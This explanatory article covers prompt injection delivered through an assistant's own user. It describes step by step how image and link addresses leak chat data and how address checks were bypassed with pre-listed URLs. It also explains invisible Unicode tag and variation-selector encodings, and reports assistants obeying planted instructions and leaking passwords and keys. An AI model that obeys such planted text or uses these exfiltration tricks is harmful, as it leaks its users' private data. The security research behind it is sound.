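# Attacks that reach an AI assistant through its own user

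## How a stranger's instructions come to carry the user's authority

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, set up to answer questions and carry out tasks for its user. In a user-delivered attack, the legitimate user gives the assistant an attacker's instructions without knowing what they do. The user may paste in a paragraph from a web page that contains extra text, try out a prompt that someone posted online, or click a link that opens the assistant with a request already typed in. The user may also install a custom assistant, which is a chatbot that someone else has configured, or a skill, which is a package of instructions for a particular task. The attacker doesn't need a password or have to break into anything, because the user delivers the instructions and the assistant gives them much the same weight as the user's own.

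### One sequence of tokens

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and puts them in a single sequence. That sequence contains the maker's standing instructions, the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation and any web page or email the assistant has fetched. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the sequence is the model's only input. Markers in it, called role tags, record whether each stretch of text came from the system, the user, the assistant itself or a tool such as a web browser.

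The tags matter because developers train models to give some sources more weight than others. OpenAI (2025) ranks these sources in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the instructions of the developer who built the application, and then the user's. Web pages, emails, attached files and quoted text come last, with "No Authority". The model should treat them as information and ignore any instructions they contain, unless OpenAI, the developer or the user has told it to follow them.

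OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged", though OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. The ranking is an aim that the models fall short of. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), a German news article on the revision, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

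Ye and colleagues tested how well the tags work, using models that OpenAI released in 2025. They asked an agent (an assistant that can act on a computer) to summarise a web page containing a hidden command, written to look like the user's, to upload a file of secret keys. One small open-weight model obeyed 26% of the time, and the others at most 2%. When the researchers added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. They also trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to estimate which role a model was assigning to a piece of text, regardless of its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to get private data out of an agent, the attack worked 2% of the time where this confusion of roles was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

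So a stranger who plants instructions in a web page has to make them look like someone else's, and these models mostly resisted the plainer attempts. When the user pastes a stranger's text, no disguise is needed, because the text arrives inside the user's message, under a genuine user tag.

OpenAI anticipated this in a worked example from its 2025 Model Spec. A user asks for help turning an article on productivity into an email to colleagues and pastes the article below the request. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward any matches to an outside address. OpenAI wants the assistant to draft the email, point out the odd line and ask whether the user meant it. More generally, the company asks the model to make a "best effort attempt" to work out where text from other sources begins and ends, and to treat that text as though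 the user had put it in quotation marks.

The model has to guess from wording and context who wrote the text. If it correctly identifies pasted text as a stranger's, it gives that text the lowest priority; otherwise, the stranger's instructions carry the same authority as the user's. The guess is hard because people constantly paste instructions that they do want followed, such as a colleague's list of corrections or a prompt they found online and want to try in full.

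Other ways of delivering an attack give the text a slightly different standing:

- A prefilled link, which opens an assistant with a prompt already in its input box, puts the stranger's words where the user's own typing would go. They may be the entire message, with no request from the user beside them for the model to compare.
- The instructions in a custom assistant can outrank the user's. OpenAI counts people who make custom GPTs, the custom assistants in ChatGPT, among its developers, and a developer's instruction prevails over a user's where the two conflict.
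- A rules file is a text file in a software project that tells a coding assistant how to behave there. The assistant reads it with a tool, so by default it has no authority. But OpenAI expects the assistant to act on such files when a user asks for work on the project, on the ground that the user has implicitly delegated authority to them.

A stranger who speaks through the user can ask for no more than the user could, and the maker's prohibitions still apply. This limit hardly matters to an attacker who wants private data, since users legitimately ask assistants every day to read their mail, summarise it and send the summary to someone. The limit may also have loosened slightly. As Mowshowitz notes, the October 2026 revision moved OpenAI's rule on controlling side effects, which in the 2025 version included sending emails and spending money, from the top level of the ranking down to the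 user's level. A user can now explicitly set the rule aside, and so, in principle, can an attacker whose text passes for the user's. How much this changes in practice is unclear.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and social engineering

Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow instructions that the person it works for did not intend. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) class it with confused-deputy attacks, an older family in computer security in which a program uses its legitimate powers for someone who has no right to them. The payload is the part of a text that carries the attacker's instructions.

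Direct injection is prompt injection that arrives in the user's message. Indirect injection arrives in material the assistant reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. The hidden command in the page that Ye and colleagues had their agent summarise was an indirect injection.

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user tries to make a model break its maker's rules, for instance to get instructions for building a weapon. The user is knowingly the attacker. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research literature, notes that writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as synonyms.

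Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something that harms them or their organisation. For example, a caller might pose as a bank's fraud department and persuade a customer to read out a security code. Every computer involved may be working as designed. User-delivered attacks share features with several of these categories, and existing definitions classify them differently.

### How private data leaves through a web address

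Many attacks on assistants aim at exfiltration, which means sending private data to the attacker. The usual method relies on the fact that a browser loading a picture or a page sends the item's full address to the server that holds it, and an address can contain almost any text.

Suppose Maria has been planning her week with an assistant and has mentioned a dentist's appointment on Tuesday at three. She then pastes in a recipe from a cooking site and asks for a shopping list. The site's owner has added a line to the recipe that Maria hasn't noticed. In it, he asks the assistant to include a picture from his server in its answer and to put a note about the conversation in the picture's web address. If the assistant complies, the attack proceeds as follows.

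1. The model writes the shopping list. Beneath it, it writes the short piece of code that stands for a picture in a chat window. The code contains a web address made up of the name of the owner's server, the name of a picture file and, tacked on at the end, the words "dentist-tuesday-3pm".
2. Maria's browser displays the answer. To show the picture it has to request it from the owner's server, and it does this at once, without a click from Maria. The request includes the whole address.
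3. The server sends back a picture, or an error. Either will do, because the server has already written the address it received into its log, as web servers routinely do.
4. The owner opens the log and reads when Maria is seeing her dentist.

Maria sees a shopping list with a small picture under it, or perhaps a broken one. The same steps would work with a password or a summary of a medical question instead of the appointment. An assistant that can browse could send the information without a picture, by opening a page at such an address itself. The 2025 Model Spec gives an example. A user asking about a tax credit has given the assistant their income and social security number, and a website recommends an "instant" check at an address with both figures filled in. Opening that address would give the figures to whoever runs the site, so OpenAI wants the assistant to look for a more legitimate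 source.

*Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) describes a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against GPT-4V, then OpenAI's new model for reading images. Rehberger typed a snippet of private conversation and uploaded a cartoon whose speech bubbles contained instructions. The model followed them and encoded the conversation into the address of a picture on Rehberger's server, where the log showed that it had arrived. Willison was surprised that this worked, because he had assumed OpenAI would stop the chat window from loading pictures from outside servers. Rehberger had reported the weakness to the company that April.

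Willison argued that these attacks work because language models are "gullible". They follow the instructions in front of them, and would be useless if they did not. Three years later, in experiments by Ye and colleagues, most models ignored a simple hidden command to upload a file, an improvement on following whatever a cartoon's speech bubbles contained. But the same models obeyed more than half the time when the command was better disguised.

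### What an assistant can reach in late 2026

Rehberger's demonstration leaked one conversation, but an assistant in December 2026 may be able to leak far more, and it can also take actions. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, which are agents inside ChatGPT that keep working after the user closes the app. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user lets it access. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20. Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct compete for the same customers.

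In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-matching policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the Dot must know what the user bought and when, and have a way of dealing with the shop. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will also soon have their own email addresses.

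OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how each Dot works on its own separate computer and goes through a further check before it acts. Subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. An approval step gives the user a chance to catch an instruction they pasted without reading. It helps less when the attacker has persuaded the user to want the action.

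Many assistants also have a saved memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. An instruction that enters an ordinary chat stops having an effect when the chat ends, but one that gets into the saved memory can affect answers weeks later, when the user has long forgotten the text or link that brought it in. KIberblick reports that OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on how models should use memories, past conversations and material from tools.

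### Five questions to ask of each case

User-delivered attacks differ in ways that affect what to call them, how to stop them and whom to blame. Five questions reveal these differences.

1. Who wrote the instructions? The author may be a criminal, but may also be a researcher demonstrating a weakness or a business that wants assistants to speak well of it.
2. Could the user read them? Some payloads sit in plain sight at the bottom of a long text. Others are invisible on the screen, or visible but meaningless to a human reader.
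3. What did the user do? Pasting a text, clicking a link and installing a piece of software take different amounts of thought, and they leave different chances to look before acting.
4. What could the assistant then do? An assistant that can only write a reply is a much smaller prize than one that fetches web addresses, reads mail, writes to its saved memory or spends money.
5. Who was harmed? Usually it is the user, but a mailbox holds other people's secrets as well, and an employee's assistant may expose the employer. Where a researcher ran the attack on a test account, the answer is nobody, and the case is evidence of what could happen to a real user, which is weaker than evidence that it has.

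## Web pages that add instructions to the text a user copies

A web page can change the text a user copies from it, though most people expect to paste exactly what they copied. When someone copies a passage, the browser sends the page a copy event, and a script on the page can respond by putting different text on the clipboard. In April 2023, the software engineer Roman Samoilenko showed how a website could use this feature to make ChatGPT leak its users' conversations.

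### Samoilenko's attack

Samoilenko, in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, describes an attack with four steps.

1. A user visits the attacker's page, selects some text and copies it.
2. A script catches the copy event, adds a prompt to the selected text and puts the result on the clipboard. This takes a few lines of code, which can cover a single paragraph or the whole page.
3. The user pastes the text into ChatGPT and sends it, perhaps with a question of their own.
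4. The added prompt has the model leak data from the chat through a picture's address, the same trick as in Maria's recipe. Here the picture is a single transparent pixel.

The extra text isn't on the attacker's page, so even someone who read the page closely would find nothing wrong. It first becomes visible in ChatGPT's input box, after the user pastes it. Samoilenko mainly advised users to glance over what they had copied, though he thought very few people do.

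He coined terms for the two techniques he had combined. In a *copied prompt injection*, a website secretly adds a prompt to the text a user copies, either with a script or by hiding it in the passage. A *persistent prompt injection* makes the model add something to all its later answers in the same chat.

The second kind kept leaking data after the first answer. In his test, Samoilenko used the pasted prompt to tell ChatGPT to attach the invisible picture to every later answer, put the user's latest message in the picture's address, and not comment on it. He then asked ChatGPT for the tallest building in the world and the first president of the United States, and his server received both questions. A real user would have kept leaking messages until they started a new chat, because "persistent" attacks in 2023 lasted only for a single chat.

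Samoilenko also tried some less ambitious payloads, which he put into a harmless text about raccoons. One made ChatGPT include a link in its answer, and a criminal could have pointed that link at a fake login page. Another put the user's code into the address of a link, so that the code would leak if the user clicked. A third added an advertisement. He pointed out that a site's owner could also use the method just to count how often people pasted a text into ChatGPT and see what they asked about it.

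### Where it failed, and OpenAI's first fix

Samoilenko warned that the attack was harder to carry out than it sounded. ChatGPT's answers vary from one run to the next, so a prompt that had worked could stop working. The result also depended on the earlier conversation, the prompt's position in the text and how the user worded the next message. He didn't measure how often the attack succeeded.

ChatGPT readily copied the user's earlier messages or code into the address, but Samoilenko found it "very difficult" to get passwords or API keys (the codes programs use to log in to online services). Even so, in one of his tests a password went to his server because it was part of the code ChatGPT had just corrected.

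Slow replies also made the attack easier to notice. ChatGPT displays an answer as it writes it, so when the service was busy, a user might have watched a long, strange address appear piece by piece.

Willison (2023), in a blog post with the same title as Samoilenko's article, called the attack "ingenious" and later added that OpenAI had "finally started mitigating this in December 2023". By then eight months had passed. Rehberger, who had first reported the weakness, examined the fix in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, on his blog Embrace The Red. Before displaying a picture, the web version of ChatGPT now checked with an OpenAI server whether the picture's address was safe. Rehberger prepared 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed the check, which was enough for him to leak "hi" one letter at a time. The iPhone app didn't have the check.

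Microsoft had faced the same problem in its Bing chatbot and chose a blunter fix. It generally blocked images from outside servers in May 2023, as Rehberger recalls in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Both fixes addressed how the data got out, but a web page could still change the clipboard, and a model could still follow instructions in what the user pasted.

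### Schwartzman's way round the address check

Attackers could also exploit ChatGPT's ability to open web pages itself. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) describes an attack that used this ability to extract personal data from the GPT-4 and GPT-4o versions of ChatGPT.

In Schwartzman's attack, the attacker persuades the user to paste a text so long that a few extra lines are easy to overlook, without tampering with the clipboard. Schwartzman used a large piece of code from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and suggested luring people with the promise that ChatGPT says something unbelievable when given code. The hidden prompt made ChatGPT reply with one line of mock boredom, so the victim would get the promised joke. The attack relies on social engineering, unlike Samoilenko's, in which the victim wants the copied text for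 their own purposes.

OpenAI had foreseen part of this attack, and ChatGPT would open a web address only if it appeared in the prompt. It refused when a prompt asked it to insert the user's age into an address and open the result.

Schwartzman got around the rule by writing out all the addresses beforehand, one for each age bracket, and asking ChatGPT to open the one that matched the user. Each address was in the prompt, so it passed the check, and the attacker learned the user's age bracket from which address ChatGPT requested. The user didn't even need to have told ChatGPT their age, since a remark about retiring in five years would be enough.

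This works for anything with a short list of possible values. For data with many possible values, such as a postal code, Schwartzman relied on ChatGPT also opening shortened versions of a web address in the prompt, and used the length of each shortened address to signal a digit. ChatGPT made mistakes when it shortened the addresses itself, so he added a small program to the pasted text for it to run. This method was slower, which made it easier to notice, and it could send only ten characters at a time because ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt. A small box above the answer told the user that ChatGPT had opened an address, but only after the data had been sent.

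Without saved memory, an attacker could collect only what the user had revealed in the current chat. Schwartzman described how an attacker could use saved memory to get more with two pasted texts. The first would tell ChatGPT to remember the user's age, or any hint of it, whenever it came up. The second, perhaps a month later, would collect what ChatGPT had saved. The user would have to paste altered text both times, and Schwartzman's published demonstrations cover only the collecting.

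OpenAI classed Schwartzman's report as "non applicable", but his central idea continued to work when others used it. By 2025 OpenAI had tightened its rule so that ChatGPT opened web addresses only exactly as given. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes how Radware got around the tightened rule by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. Radware's instructions arrived by email, so no one had to paste anything. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, Radware reported the problem in September 2025 and OpenAI patched it in mid-December.

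OpenAI described a different approach in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning. An address made up to carry someone's data should fail this test.

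Pasted text may be an exception. Rehberger believes, with some hesitation, that ChatGPT treats any address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of the chat. If so, it would treat a stranger's addresses as safe once the user pasted them, and a list like Schwartzman's might still pass. No one seems to have published a test of this. The new rule also appears to have failed at least once by another route. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) reports that, six days after OpenAI's post, ChatGPT 5.2 sent a fictitious user's birthday to the researchers' server inside an address, after the user had asked for a summary of a web page.

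### Instructions inside documents

People also give assistants a stranger's words by uploading a file. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, tested this on seven assistants through their ordinary websites. They put one plain-language instruction, labelled as a system instruction, in the middle of an innocuous Word document, then uploaded the file and asked for something routine, such as a summary.

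The team tried four instructions, telling the assistant to say that it couldn't process the file, to reply with an unrelated sentence about the weather, to recommend a website instead of summarising, or to call the document outdated and useless.

| Assistant | False error message | Unrelated sentence | Link to a website | Hostile summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
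| DeepSeek R1 | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Kimi | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ignored | Ignored | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Perplexity | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Obeyed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| ChatGPT 4o | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

The instruction worked in 15 of the 28 combinations. The hostile summary worked most often, and it is also the hardest for a user to catch, since a summary that calls a document outdated looks like an honest opinion. The table is only a rough guide, because Lian and colleagues give one verdict for each combination without saying how many attempts it was based on, and they noticed that Kimi's responses varied when they repeated the same test.

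In a further experiment, they told Grok 3 a database password and then uploaded a document containing an instruction to find any secrets in the conversation. Grok had just warned that the password was weak and said that it wouldn't store or use it. It then put the password into the address of a link and recommended that the user visit it for more information. So not every later assistant was as hard to extract passwords from as Samoilenko found ChatGPT in 2023, although the user still had to click the link.

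Lian and colleagues say the problem arises because many services join the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of the file into one prompt without clearly marking where each came from. The model can then mistake a sentence in the file for something the user wants. They inferred this from outside, since the companies don't publish how they assemble prompts. Their explanation also can't be complete, because every language model receives its input as one sequence, as Ye and colleagues point out, yet Claude and ChatGPT ignored all four instructions. Training, clearer markers or filters on uploaded files might account for the difference. Lian and colleagues couldn't tell which, and described whatever defences exist as "ad hoc, undocumented".

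Their paper presents pasted text as part of the same problem, but all their tests used uploads. A service can label an uploaded file as a file but can't easily label pasted text, so the same instructions might well succeed more often when pasted.

All seven assistants now have successors, which still sometimes act on planted text. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex a PDF algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that only software could read. Both noticed something odd about the document but still solved the sixth problem. The request was harmless and fitted the task, so this doesn't show that they would have leaked a password.

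*Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more damaging example. A researcher hid instructions in a Word document that made Microsoft 365 Copilot alter a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file. Anyone who then used that file with Copilot could pass the instructions on again, without any contact with the original attacker. Microsoft had issued two fixes, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

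### Copy interception since 2025

Interest in the clipboard revived in October 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Fortune (2025) reported a demonstration in which the buttons on a web page overwrote the clipboard with a malicious link. The agent clicks a button while browsing for its user, and the user later pastes the link and lands on a fake login page. Android Authority quoted Pliny, the hacker behind the demonstration, as telling his followers that the button's code is hidden in the page's script, so the agent has "zero awareness" of the text it has copied. This reverses Samoilenko's attack, because the assistant does the copying and the payload is a link meant to fool the human.

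A second demonstration, closer to the original, targeted Atlas, which has one bar for both web addresses and requests to the agent. In *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, Jordà (2025) created a string that looks like a web address but contains a small error and instructions in ordinary words. When a user pastes it into the bar, Atlas does not recognise it as an address and treats the whole string as a request from the user. In the test, the agent opened a website named in the string. Jordà suggests that an attacker could put such a string behind a "Copy link" button to send people to a fake Google page or have the agent delete files from their Google Drive, but he names no victims.

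As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone using copy interception against an assistant's users outside a demonstration. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a method for automatically attacking agents to find their weaknesses, nevertheless has a category for hidden content that travels with copied data.

In a trick known as ClickFix, criminals use a web page or email to persuade someone to copy a command and run it on their own computer. MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists several real campaigns that relied on it. In May 2025, Rehberger's *AI ClickFix* adapted the trick to AI agents. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a page's instructions much as a human victim would.

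One likely reason criminals have preferred commands to prompts is that a command can give them control of the whole computer, while a prompt pasted into a chatbot gives them at most a conversation. The lack of known cases may also be because this kind of attack leaves little evidence beyond the added text in a chat history, which the user may never reread.

An attacker can gain more when the assistant is an agent with access to the user's files. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, testing the company's own defences, emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, its coding agent. The prompt looked like a routine task but included a step that sent the employee's cloud login keys to an outside server. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The company explains that its model-level defences are meant to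 detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for every step.

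## Instructions hidden in invisible Unicode characters

The user in Samoilenko's attack could still notice the added prompt in ChatGPT's input box. An attacker can hide the prompt by writing it in tag characters, a block of Unicode code points from U+E0000 to U+E007F that most software doesn't display. A user could read all of the pasted text and notice nothing odd, while some models would read the hidden part as if it were plain English.

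### What tag characters are for

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, called a code point, so that computers can exchange text. People write code points in hexadecimal, a base-16 number system that uses the letters A to F as extra digits. Capital H, for example, is U+0048.

*Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text* (Whistler and Adams, 1999) proposed tag characters to record which language a piece of text is in. A program would spell out the language's code, such as "fr" for French, in a second copy of ASCII, a set of 128 characters that includes unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation. The copy had its own code points so that no program would confuse the label with the text.

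In *For v3*, a message to a mailing list of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, a participant recalls that the designers deliberately put tag characters in a remote part of Unicode, where each one takes up four bytes, as a hint not to use them much. Few people used them. Whistler, Adams and colleagues (2010) retired the scheme in *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters*, calling it "an idea whose time never quite came". They thought that if retiring it affected internet security at all, the effect "should be positive".

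Unicode doesn't delete characters, so the tags stayed in the standard, and in 2017 they gained a second use in some flag emoji. Most flag emoji rely on two-letter country codes, which England, Scotland and Wales don't have. So the emoji for the Welsh flag is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell "gbwls" and one more that marks the end. A phone that supports this sequence displays the Welsh flag.

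A phone that doesn't recognise an emoji made of a black flag and six tag characters shows only the black flag. Software usually draws an empty box for a character it doesn't support, but in *Default Ignorable Code Points*, the Unicode Consortium asks it to draw nothing for certain characters, including tags. Without this rule, the phone would show a black flag and six boxes. The rule also hides whole sentences written in tag characters.

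In its 2026 draft of the emoji standard, the Unicode Consortium says that software which supports flag emoji made with tag characters should show a "missing emoji" symbol when the tags don't form a valid flag, partly to make deception harder. This safeguard seems to be rare. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) found that text with a hidden sentence looked the same as the original in every program they tried.

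Tag characters are not always invisible. For the October 2024 Language Log post *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, the linguist Mark Liberman made a file containing the words "Language Log" in tag characters between two square brackets. He saw only the brackets, but several readers saw a jumble of accented letters and symbols between them, apparently because their browsers had misidentified the file's encoding. Liberman thought it would be safer if all software displayed tag characters as gibberish.

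### How "Hi" becomes invisible

To turn an ASCII character into a tag character, one adds E0000 to its code point.

| | H | i |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character | U+0048 | U+0069 |
| Tag character | U+E0048 | U+E0069 |

Suppose Maria copies the word "Soup" from a recipe site whose owner has put an invisible "Hi" after it. She also copies the two invisible characters, without seeing them.

| Place | Content |
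|---|---|
| The web page on Maria's screen | Soup |
| The clipboard | S, o, u, p, U+E0048, U+E0069 |
| The assistant's input box | Soup |
| The model's input | Tokens for "Soup", then tokens for the two tag characters, unless the company has removed them |

The clipboard stores text as code points, so copying preserves characters that the screen doesn't show. Unlike Samoilenko's version, this attack doesn't need a script to run when the user copies the text. The hidden text can be in the page, or in a document or message that several people pass along before someone pastes it.

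Aiersilan and colleagues sent an assignment containing a 256-byte message hidden in this way through various programs, copied it out again and checked whether the message was intact. It survived in Word, Google Docs, PDF files, Gmail, Outlook, Slack, Discord, Notion and three widely used teaching platforms. Posts on X and some versions of Apple Notes on the iPhone lost it.

The way these characters are stored helps explain why a model can read the result. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, the invisible H consists of the four bytes F3 A0 81 88, and the invisible i of F3 A0 81 A9. The first three bytes are the same for every letter, and the fourth goes up by one from each letter to the next. A model that receives rare characters as separate bytes therefore receives the text in something like a simple cipher.

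Cisco's blog gives a similar explanation, which it credits to Rich Harang. In this account, the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, separates each hidden character into a tag part and the original character, and the model attends only to the original. Rehberger suspected that the models' training data had also contained tag characters. Both explanations are plausible, but neither author tested them. Tokenizers also differ between companies. Aiersilan and colleagues concluded that the tokenizers of Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral Large lose the characters, so a hidden instruction never reaches the model.

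### Goodside's picture and Rehberger's hidden replies

On 11 January 2024, the researcher Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that ChatGPT would follow instructions written in tag characters. He pasted in an ordinary-looking text with a hidden request, and ChatGPT used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to draw a picture. The picture was harmless, but it showed that text the user couldn't see could trigger one of the assistant's tools. Another Twitter user soon found that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, also read tag characters.

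People share useful prompts on websites and on GitHub, a site for software projects. Cisco pointed out that an attacker could easily reach victims by posting a good prompt with an instruction hidden inside it. Anyone who copied the prompt into an assistant would copy the hidden instruction too. When Cisco's team wrote this, they knew of little evidence that anyone besides researchers had used the technique.

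A few days after Goodside's post, Rehberger showed that models can write tag characters as well as read them. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* describes a custom GPT that repeats the user's input in invisible form between the words START and END. Nothing was visible between the two words on the screen, but the hidden text appeared when Rehberger pasted the reply into a decoding tool he had built. He called the technique ASCII smuggling. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions* uses the term for both writing and decoding hidden messages.

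An attacker can also get data out by having the model write it in invisible characters. In the earlier example, Maria's dentist's appointment ended up in a picture's web address, where a careful user might have spotted it. If the model writes the appointment in tag characters, it can attach it to a link that looks normal. The data can also leave when the user copies the assistant's answer into an email or a public post, because the invisible characters are copied too.

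Rehberger used hidden links of this kind to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Language Log cites a report from August 2024 that Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

Invisible text also weakens the approval step that many agents depend on. Rehberger noted that a person may approve, forward or copy a message without seeing all of it. Even a careful reader will miss the hidden instructions if the approval screen doesn't show the tag characters.

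### FireTail's tests of six assistants

In September 2025, the security company FireTail tested six assistants. According to Cyber Security News, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove tag characters effectively, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September, and Google decided to take no action.

FireTail's results cover attacks that reach the assistant by different routes, and only one of them goes through the user's message. In that test, which BeyondMachines describes, the visible prompt asked for five random words, and hidden text after it began with the word "Ignore". A user who copied such a prompt from a website would deliver the attack themselves.

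The more alarming demonstrations used Google Calendar, which Gemini can read for its user. vict0ni, a researcher on the FireTail project, sent an invitation whose title appeared on screen as "Meeting." Gemini read it out as "Meeting. It is optional." Other hidden text replaced the meeting's link and description and listed Barack Obama as the organiser. Gemini took in the false details even if the victim never accepted or opened the invitation.

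That is indirect injection, because the user never handles the attacker's text. Another of FireTail's examples is also indirect injection. A product review contains a hidden advertisement for a fraudulent shop, and an assistant repeats it when summarising the reviews.

The distinction affects what we can conclude about pasted text from the list of vulnerable assistants. BeyondMachines links DeepSeek's weakness to prompts and Grok's to posts on X, and says Gemini was especially exposed through its connection to Gmail and the calendar. A company could filter one of these routes and leave another open. Aiersilan and colleagues provided better evidence about pasted text for Gemini and Grok in 2026.

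### Codes that a model has to be taught

Other Unicode characters besides tag characters can be invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 Unicode control and formatting characters in a terminal window, a text document and a spreadsheet. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, although some might show up in other software.

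Variation selectors are a separate group of 256 characters that change how the character before them looks, for example by switching an emoji between black-and-white and colour. They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, as Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte value and a string of them can encode any data. The programmer Paul Butler popularised this method in early 2025.

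Rehberger then showed in Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* that two invisible characters are enough to hide text. He writes the text in binary, using an invisible multiplication sign for each 0 and an invisible plus sign for each 1, so the letter A (01000001) becomes eight invisible characters. He admits that the method is wasteful, but a filter that blocks only tag characters would miss it, and an attacker could pick a different pair.

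| Code | Invisible characters needed for "Hi" | What models can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | 2 | Some read it without help |
| Variation selectors | 2 | They generally need the rule for decoding it |
| Rehberger's two-character code | 16 | They generally need the rule, and a tool makes decoding more reliable |

A rule is probably needed because Unicode assigns no letters to variation selectors, though it does tie U+E0048 to the letter H. Anyone who hides text in variation selectors therefore has to choose a scheme. H is U+E0138 in the scheme FireTail used, and U+E0148 in the one used by garak's *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the manual for a program that tests language models for weaknesses. A model that receives one of these characters can't determine the intended letter from the character alone.

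FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs*, published in January 2026, describes a test in which researchers gave Gemini a smiley emoji that concealed the word "hello". Gemini detected some unusual characters but couldn't decipher them. After the researchers explained the arithmetic for turning each character back into a letter, Gemini carried out hidden commands straight away.

The full demonstration used a moon emoji containing a hidden command to print only a certain phrase. The visible text gave the decoding rule and a plea to hurry because of an important meeting. Gemini followed the command, and Grok did so on the second attempt, but ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not.

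A user who pasted that prompt couldn't have seen the command but would have seen the rule for decoding it, and a paragraph of arithmetic about an emoji might well make someone suspicious. These codes are therefore less useful than tag characters for tricking a user, at least as long as models need to be given the rule.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how much the explanation matters. Graves asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 30 trivia questions, each containing a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. He wrote the instructions either in tag characters or in a two-character binary code like Rehberger's. In some runs the model could write and run small programs, and in some the system prompt mentioned the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. Graves collected 8,308 answers.

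When the models had no hints and could not run programs, they gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run programs but still had no hints, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both hints and programs, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions in tag characters every time. GPT-5.2 almost never did, but it gave the hidden answer in about 70% of runs with the binary code.

These high figures show what a model can decode when told to. An attacker can't normally write in the system prompt, as Graves acknowledges, and would have to put the hint somewhere else. Rehberger expects models to need less help as they improve, and he noted in 2025 that some could already work out such codes without running a program.

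### Pasted assignments in 2026

The most recent tests of pasted text come from a tool that Aiersilan and colleagues at George Washington University built to help teachers. The tool adds an invisible instruction to a homework assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the chatbot also receives the instruction, which is to start its answer with a reminder about honest work and end it with a fixed code. A student who hands in the answer unread also hands in the code, which can show the teacher that the answer came from a chatbot.

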